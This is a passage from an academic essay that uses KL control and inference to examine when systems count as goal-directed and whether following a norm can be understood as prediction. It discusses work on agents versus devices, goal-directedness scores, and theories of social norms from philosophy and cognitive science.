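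A test based on disturbances gives a nearly opposite answer. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it returns to the same end state after being disturbed. By that standard, the particle is directed toward the bottom of the valley it is already in, and the crossing happens when a disturbance prevents it from returning. A familiar difficulty is that a ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom. Heylighen excludes the ball by considering only systems far from equilibrium. The paper objects that this also excludes the lifelike patterns in the computer simulation Lenia, which meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness but have no explicit energy.

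### Telling useful attributions from trivial ones

Even if almost anything can be described as pursuing a goal, we can ask when that description is worth using. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) treats this as a Bayesian comparison between describing a system as a "device", by how it responds to its inputs, and as an "agent", by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. For a neural network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

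In their experiments, an object moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends on the object's last move and on what is in front of it. Under the agent hypothesis, the object is heading for one of the balloons but makes some mistakes. Both hypotheses start with equal probability. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigns to the observed moves, so a lower number means a better explanation.

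| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours the agent by odds of more than 900 to 1, and even the clumsy path favours it strongly. But the conclusion about the fourth path reverses once agents are allowed to change their minds, so it depends on which agents the observer thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and present the result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's assumptions.

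This also explains how they avoid the theorem about deterministic policies. Their list of four balloons leaves out goals such as "make exactly these moves or lose everything". With an unlimited list, they would give longer descriptions a lower prior probability, and the description of a goal that spells out every move is at least as long as a description of the device.

The same idea applies to the walker. If we take even steps as the default, a goal explains its three step probabilities with a single number, the end cost of ln 5. A walk of 20 steps has 210 combinations of position and time, and a description by habit could need a separate probability for each, so the goal is a much shorter description. But the particles that crossed the double well also have a short description, "they ended at +1", so a short description doesn't prove that anything was aiming for a goal.

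*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The method takes a utility function, works out the maximum-entropy policy for it at every temperature, and finds the policy that best predicts what the system does. The score is the average log probability this policy gives to the system's actions, minus the average if every action were equally likely. A mouse with two ways to turn scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 if it turns toward the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 if it always does. The score doesn't change if we double the utility, and it is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows negative temperatures.

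MacDermott and colleagues avoid trivial goals by letting the utility depend on what happens in the world but not on the system's own actions. If it could depend on those actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score for doing what it does. They note that, for this reason, scoring a language model on the text it writes would tell us little.

For the double well, we can model the noise as a fair coin toss at every small step and treat each toss as a decision. The score over all trajectories is then zero for any utility. It becomes positive only if we discard the trajectories that didn't cross the barrier, which fits the earlier diagnosis.

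However, the measure can't distinguish the goal-seeking walker from the walker with habits. Both score 0.31, the KL divergence of their steps from a fair coin. The measure compares every system with uniformly random action, which in effect means assuming an even q, so any other habit counts as evidence of a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead proposes comparing how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies at random, one more goal-directed than the other, but the result still depends on the baseline.

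*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency, and that we should look at the mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues also expect that understanding a network's internal algorithm could show which variables its goal concerns and whether that goal would survive a change of environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a step in this direction by judging an agent's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the true state of the world. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), however, argues that neither behaviour nor mechanism allows an objective measurement.

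That conclusion seems too strong for systems whose q we know. When a developer fine-tunes a language model with a KL penalty and reaches the optimum, q is the original model, so anyone with both models can compare them. In the earlier example with λ = 0.25, the log ratio of new to old probability is 4 higher for the right answer than for the wrong one, and multiplying by λ recovers the reward difference of 1. This recovers the goal that training added. The original model's inclinations remain in q, and we can describe them as habits or as the result of an earlier goal.

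## What the equivalence says about agents that act to satisfy norms

We often explain behaviour by a rule instead of a goal. A driver stops at a red light because the law requires it, even if the road is empty and stopping achieves nothing. The equivalence seems to explain such cases simply, as a kind of prediction. The agent would condition on the rule having been kept, as if this were evidence, and act according to the resulting posterior.

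### What a norm is

Suppose everyone in a library whispers. If this is only a regularity, a single shout makes it false that everyone whispers. If it reflects a preference for quiet, a reader who stops caring about quiet has made no mistake. If it is a constraint, because all the visitors have lost their voices, nobody can shout. If whispering is a norm, a visitor can shout, but doing so is incorrect, and the norm still applies to everyone afterwards, including that visitor.

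A norm is a standard by which behaviour counts as correct or incorrect, and it stays in force when someone violates it. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly describes social norms as rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) adds an account of what puts a norm in force. It defines a behaviour as normative if a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. This definition can be used to identify a community's norms, but not to judge whether they are good.

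In KL control, the passive dynamics q describe regularities, the cost R describes preferences, and moves with zero probability under q represent constraints. KL control has no separate term for norms, so anyone using it to describe norm-following has to build the description from those parts.

### The argument in steps

The case for treating norm-following as prediction runs as follows:

1. Acting to satisfy a norm is choosing trajectories on which the norm is met.
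2. We can write that choice as conditioning on the norm's being met.
3. Conditioning is what a predictor does.
4. So following a norm is a kind of prediction.

The two-step walker seems to bear this out. If the norm is "end at +2", a walker that follows it takes the trajectory "up, up". Someone who learns that a randomly moving walker ended at +2 infers the same trajectory, because conditioning on that outcome rules out all the others.

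### Meeting a norm without following it

An uncontrolled walker ends at +2 a quarter of the time. Those walks meet the norm by chance. Conditioning selects those walks, so here it can't distinguish following the norm from meeting it by chance.

A defender of the argument can reply that we should look at policies instead of single trajectories, because a walker that follows the norm reaches +2 reliably and a lucky one does not. This reply rules out luck, but reliable behavior can still match a norm by coincidence. For example, a driver whose old car can't go faster than 25 miles an hour reliably keeps to a limit of 30 without following it.

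We could find this out by lowering the limit to 20. A law-abiding driver would slow down, and the driver of the old car might carry on at 25. So whether an agent is following a norm depends partly on what it would do if the norm were different. We can't get that information from the distribution of trajectories under one norm, but we can get it from a set of distributions, one for each possible norm. We can compute such a set with KL control by solving the problem again with different costs.

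Some norms also concern an agent's reasons. An apology should be sincere, for example, and two people can say the same words with different degrees of sincerity. We could include the agent's internal states in the trajectory, but we would then need to know which of them count as sincerity. With these amendments, we can defend the idea that following a norm means choosing a suitable trajectory, though a suitable trajectory now requires much more than the right outcome.

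### Penalties and absolute norms

As before, an infinite penalty corresponds to evidence that is certain, and a finite one to weaker evidence, like the bell. The table shows what the optimal walker does under each penalty.

| Penalty for missing +2 | Probability of violation | KL cost | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 5 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.916 |
| ln 300 | 0.010 | 1.320 | 1.376 |
| Infinite | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

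With a penalty of ln 5, the walker violates the norm in three walks out of eight. Its control is still optimal, because steering harder would add more control effort than it would remove in expected penalty. But every walk that violates the norm is incorrect by the norm's standard.

A finite penalty therefore works like a price. Suppose parking on a street costs 20. A driver who parks there and pays has followed the rules if the 20 is a fee, but has broken them if it is a fine. The control problem does not distinguish the fee from the fine, because the costs are the same and so the optimal policy is too.

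Higher penalties make violations rarer, but no finite penalty eliminates them. Reducing the walker's violation rate to ε requires a penalty of ln[3(1 − ε)/ε], which is about 8 for a rate of one in a thousand.

An absolute norm, with an infinite penalty, fits the argument better. The walker never violates it and departs from the passive dynamics only as much as it must, by a KL divergence of ln 4. If the norm only forbids ending at −2, the walker never takes the trajectory "down, down" and keeps the other three equally likely, which lowers the divergence to 0.29. This matches the ordinary idea that we are free to do as we like where a rule doesn't apply.

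An infinite penalty turns the norm into a constraint, so the posterior gives no guidance to an agent that has already broken it. Suppose the norm is "end at +2" and an unexpected gust pushes the walker down to −1. The walker can no longer reach +2, so the backward message at −1 is zero, and the formula for the next step divides zero by zero.

Many duties arise only after another duty has been broken. Someone who breaks a promise ought to apologise, and someone who damages a borrowed car ought to pay for the repair. Logicians who study obligation call these contrary-to-duty obligations. For the walker, we might add the norm "if you can't end at +2, end at 0". Conditioning on both norms doesn't help, because it still rules out every trajectory on which the second norm would apply.

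We can get around this by ranking the outcomes, with a penalty of R for ending at 0 and 2R for ending at −2. From −1, the walker goes up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−R)). As R grows, this probability approaches 1, while the probability of missing +2 from the start approaches zero. The limit gives a sensible policy in every state. But we had to add the ranking, and a walker at −1 is no longer conditioning on having met the original norm.

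Impossible norms are harder to handle. No two-step walk ends at +3, so if the norm is "end at +3", Z is zero and the posterior is undefined. Making the penalty finite doesn't help, because every walk incurs it, so it cancels out and the walker moves as if there were no norm. Penalising the distance from +3 would send the walker toward +2, but that replaces the norm with "get as close to +3 as you can".

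Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have a duty to do the impossible. In law, at least, a norm can still apply to people who can no longer comply with it. People who have lost all their money still owe their debts, and may have to pay them if they later find work.

An agent may also have norms that it can satisfy separately but not together. If the walker ought to end at +2 and also ought to end at −2, conditioning on both again gives a Z of zero. With a penalty of ln 5 for each violation, the walker ends at +2 or −2 with probability 0.42 each, and at 0, where it violates both norms, with probability 0.17. If we raise the penalty for missing −2 to ln 50, it ends at −2 with probability 0.88.

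This is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but it leaves out the obligations that remain after a norm is outweighed. If I miss lunch with a friend because I am taking an injured stranger to hospital, I have made the right choice and still owe my friend an explanation. The calculation includes a penalty for missing lunch, but not the duty to explain afterwards. We would have to add a separate penalty for failing to explain.

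All these examples assume that the walker can set its own transition probabilities. If chance decides part of the outcome, conditioning on the norm being met also assumes good luck, as it did in the lottery. Holding the dynamics fixed corrects this mistake, but the result is no longer plain conditioning. So we can write some norm-governed choices as conditioning, but only if the norm is absolute, the agent can meet it and has not yet broken it, and the agent can set its own transition probabilities.

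### What to correct when things go wrong

A predictor normally conditions on something it has observed, as when the friend found the spider at home or the listener heard the bell. An agent deciding what to do hasn't acted yet, so it can't have observed that the norm was met. It stipulates that the norm is met and works out what would follow.

A natural reply is that predictions can be conditional too. A traffic forecaster can estimate how long journeys would take if every driver kept to the speed limit. An agent could likewise predict what it would do if it followed a norm, and then do it.

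This describes the calculation correctly, but the prediction depends on what we condition on. If 60% of drivers obey a speed limit, we predict 60% compliance when we condition on the limit being *in force*, and 100% when we condition on it being *met*. Someone forecasting real traffic needs the first calculation, while a driver who wants to comply needs the second. The best prediction of what people do under a norm can therefore differ from what the norm requires.

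The two uses of the calculation also call for different corrections. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain exactly the same words. If the shopper's list doesn't match what he buys, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Sobel and Copp 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). The detective's mistake would be in his list, and he would correct it by changing what he has written (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Intention").

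Later philosophers called this a difference in direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire or an intention is supposed to make the world fit it. Frost (2012), in a doctoral thesis on intentional action, returns to Anscombe's own contrast between mistakes in judgment and mistakes in performance.

The walker's probabilities work like the two lists, in that we can't tell from the numbers alone which standard to apply. Suppose a computer calculates the posterior for a penalty of ln 5, prints it for a listener who has heard the bell, and sends the same numbers to the motors of a controlled walker. In both cases, about 625 of 1,000 walks should end at +2. If only 500 do, the listener should revise the model, while the walker's engineer should check the motors. If the norm is "end at +2", about 375 of the controlled walks call for correction even when everything works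 as calculated.

Sobel and Copp argue against using direction of fit to define belief and desire. If direction of fit depends on what *tends* to change after a mismatch with the world, a belief that survives all the evidence against it looks like a desire, and a wish that someone abandons at the first setback looks like a belief. If it depends on what *ought* to change, the definition already relies on a norm.

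Despite these difficulties, we don't need a definition of belief to resist the argument that norm-following is prediction. An agent should change its mind when a prediction fails, but change its conduct when it violates a norm. The formula for a posterior doesn't include that difference. If we can't state the difference without mentioning a norm, that is a further sign that conditioning alone hasn't explained norms.

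A more radical reply, from active inference, is that the brain makes no sharp distinction between beliefs and desires. In *From regularity to normativity*, Tison (2025) uses this idea to explain social norms. When a prediction and the senses disagree, the brain can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. Which it does depends on precision, roughly how much confidence it places in the prediction compared with the senses. To drink coffee, I predict that I am drinking it and give little weight to the evidence that I am not, so my arm moves to fulfil the prediction.

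The brain may well use precision to settle whether to revise a prediction or act to make it true, but that doesn't make the choice correct. A forecaster who is too sure of a sunny day to look out of the window has made a high-precision prediction, but it is still wrong if it rains. Similarly, in the framework of McGregor and colleagues, the observer has to decide what counts as success.

The equivalence also concerns probabilities, not the process that produces them. A controller can compute the optimal probabilities with any of several algorithms or have them built in as habits, so two systems that choose "up" with probability 3/4 may work in very different ways. Even if every premise of the argument held for behaviour, we would need separate evidence to conclude that people or machines follow norms *by* predicting.

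### Theories that do explain norms through prediction

Several researchers have proposed that people follow norms in roughly this way. The philosopher Matteo Colombo gives prediction a large role, but not the only one. In *Two Neurocomputational Building Blocks of Social Norm Compliance* (Colombo, 2014), he suggests that the brain uses Bayesian inference to work out what kind of social situation it is in and reinforcement learning to select an action. He includes reinforcement learning because representing a situation doesn't by itself motivate anyone to act.

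His example is a visitor who eats repeatedly at a restaurant abroad and doesn't know how much to tip. The visitor learns by reducing three kinds of prediction error:

- Sensory errors help to identify the place as a restaurant and a particular person as a waitress.
- State errors improve the visitor's picture of what leads to what. If the visitor gave excellent service at one table a probability of 0.6 and then receives it, the error is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.64.
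- Reward errors come from the goodbye, which may be cheerful or angry, and teach the visitor which tips are worth giving.

At first the visitor has to think through the consequences of each tip. Later, tipping becomes a habit that the setting triggers, without any thought about what the staff expect. Colombo presents this as a testable claim, because some other theories hold that people comply with a norm only if they have beliefs about one another's expectations. On his account, prediction helps to explain compliance only when combined with a reward that the predictions don't supply.

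Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, try to derive the motive from prediction itself. They want to explain why people feel that they should do what others expect, even when they have no reward or reputation to gain. Their starting point is that the brain uses energy to process surprises. Suppose Amelia does something that Bob didn't expect. Bob learns from it and may behave differently, which makes him harder for Amelia to predict. She can save energy by doing what he expects. In symbols, with b for Amelia's behaviour and p for Bob's prediction of it,

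Amelia's energy cost ∝ her prediction error about Bob ∝ |b − p|.

People who learn this connection come to feel uneasy at the thought of violating others' expectations, and that unease is the "sense of should".

The weakest step in the argument is the one from Bob's surprise to Amelia's. Theriault and colleagues acknowledge that Amelia may be able to foresee Bob's reaction. If he always sulks when she is late, her lateness makes him no harder to predict, so under the theory she has little reason to be punctual. They also point out that conformity competes with other needs, and that people sometimes break expectations to learn.

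Their theory isn't meant to cover every norm. They separate the sense of should from moral obligation, in which a person acts on a personal value even when it defies what others expect, such as by telling a painful truth. The first author, Theriault-Brown, has since extended the idea to morality in *Our brains use morality to save energy*. He suggests that people may die for a cause because giving up their deepest principles would force the brain to rebuild its whole model of who they are. Dying doesn't save energy, so this can only be a claim about where the feeling of duty comes from, not about what the person gains by acting on it.

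Theriault and colleagues explain why people conform, whereas Tison asks why they make others conform. Suppose the members of a group always take the same path to food, and everyone learns to predict this. When someone takes a different path, the others can reduce their prediction error either by learning that people sometimes do that or by getting the person back on the usual path. If their prediction is firm and the person is open to influence, they will tend to correct the person, for example by scolding. According to *From regularity to normativity*, this is how a regularity becomes a norm.

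The best evidence comes from young children. In experiments the paper describes, an adult did something arbitrary but deliberate during an activity, and children protested when someone else left it out. A single demonstration could be enough, but the effect disappeared if the adult's action looked accidental. Adults also tend to treat what is common as right. In one study, people who thought behaviour such as drink-driving was more common also judged it more acceptable. That correlation is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people who accept a behaviour may overestimate how common it is.

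A school bully is a difficult case for this theory. The bully predicts that other children will hand over their lunch money, and hits those who refuse. The mental process is the same as in enforcing a norm. Tison accepts this and argues that the difference lies in the group. The bully gets the money through physical strength, while a norm holds because many people share and enforce it. If enough children came to expect the payments and enforced them on one another, paying would become a norm.

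The theory is less able to explain norms that most people break. If enough members of the group start to take another path, the theory implies that the rest will learn to predict this and the scolding should fade. Many customs do die out this way, but people can go on condemning bribery in a city where nearly every official takes bribes. The difficulty is easy to miss because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". A teacher who has seen students arrive late all year may expect that they will be late and still expect them to be on time.

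The fourth theory does not use reward. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models a person as an actor with something like a large language model in the brain. An actor such as Alice predicts what a person like her does in a situation like this, then does it. If Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers being hungry and liking apples, she will probably eat the apple. She is less likely to eat it if she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden.

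This avoids stipulated evidence, because Alice conditions on a remembered rule, not on having obeyed it. She may therefore well break the rule, if people like her tend to do so. In KL control terms, she acts from q, with no cost to reweight it. The community's disapproval makes the apple forbidden. The posterior lacked a response to violations that corrects the conduct instead of the prediction, and Leibo and Tison both use sanctions to supply one.

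Leibo and colleagues claim that their theory can explain everything that theories of reward explain, and more simply. They regard even weighing up consequences as a practice that people learn because their culture approves of it. One advantage of the theory is that tastes can develop through experience, whereas a modeller who uses rewards usually has to specify them in advance. But the claim to simplicity is doubtful because, although the principle is short, the predictive network has learned from an enormous record of human behaviour, including how people respond to rewards. A flexible enough predictor can imitate almost any behaviour, so matching ours is only weak evidence that we work the same way.

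### Harmful norms reduce uncertainty too

*Thinking through other minds* (Veissière and colleagues, 2020) uses the free energy principle to explain how people learn the shared habits and norms of their culture. In a commentary, *Maladaptive social norms, cultural progress, and the free-energy principle* (2020), Colombo objects that the theory treats the value of an outcome as equivalent to its probability. If that were right, following a norm would always be valuable, because it makes social life more predictable. But harmful norms, such as those of revenge, binge drinking and female genital cutting, also make behaviour predictable.

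Colombo considers the possible reply that complying with harmful norms raises uncertainty only locally and briefly, and helps to reduce it in the long run by guiding communities toward better norms. He answers that this assumes cultures make progress, which they may not. He concludes that the theory must either keep the link between probability and value and explain only beneficial norms, or give up the link to explain harmful norms as well, in which case it no longer rests on the free energy principle.

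The objection is weaker against theories that aim only to explain why people comply with norms, because harmful norms are among the things they try to explain. Colombo's own earlier account allows people to learn immoral norms, and Leibo and colleagues note that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour. The objection does show that none of these theories can be used to determine which norms deserve to be followed.

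Colombo also complains that the theory blurs the differences between what people believe others do, what they believe others expect of them, and what they themselves prefer. The mathematics of control as inference makes these easy to confuse. In active inference, the reward for an observation is λ log p̃ plus a constant, but the preferred distribution p̃ need not be related to how often observations actually occur.

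To conclude that people value what is common, we have to set p̃ equal to the frequencies they observe. Suppose that nine in ten people in a town avenge insults and the rest forgive them. With λ = 1, this choice of p̃ gives revenge an advantage of log 0.9 − log 0.1, or 2.2 units of reward, over forgiveness. The equations work equally well if we give the same advantage to forgiveness. Kappen's result therefore isn't evidence about whether people come to prefer what they see around them. That is a question for psychology, and the experiments with children are relevant to it.

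The equivalence doesn't give the other theories much support either. Theriault and colleagues assume that prediction errors and energy costs are proportional, without deriving either from a control problem. Leibo and colleagues' actor samples from a predictor and has no cost to minimise. Colombo's 2014 account comes closest, since it combines inference with reward, but it uses ordinary reinforcement learning and would work just as well if no control problem were equivalent to inference. The equivalence does make these theories more plausible by showing that a brain equipped for inference could use the same machinery to choose actions, provided that something else supplied the costs.

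Other commentators on Veissière and colleagues' article had similar doubts. Mirski, Bickhard and colleagues (2020) argue that the free energy model can't account for norms that emerge from culture. Zefferman and Smaldino (2020) support combining models of culture and cognition, but say it "will require a bit more math" to show that the free energy principle can do this.
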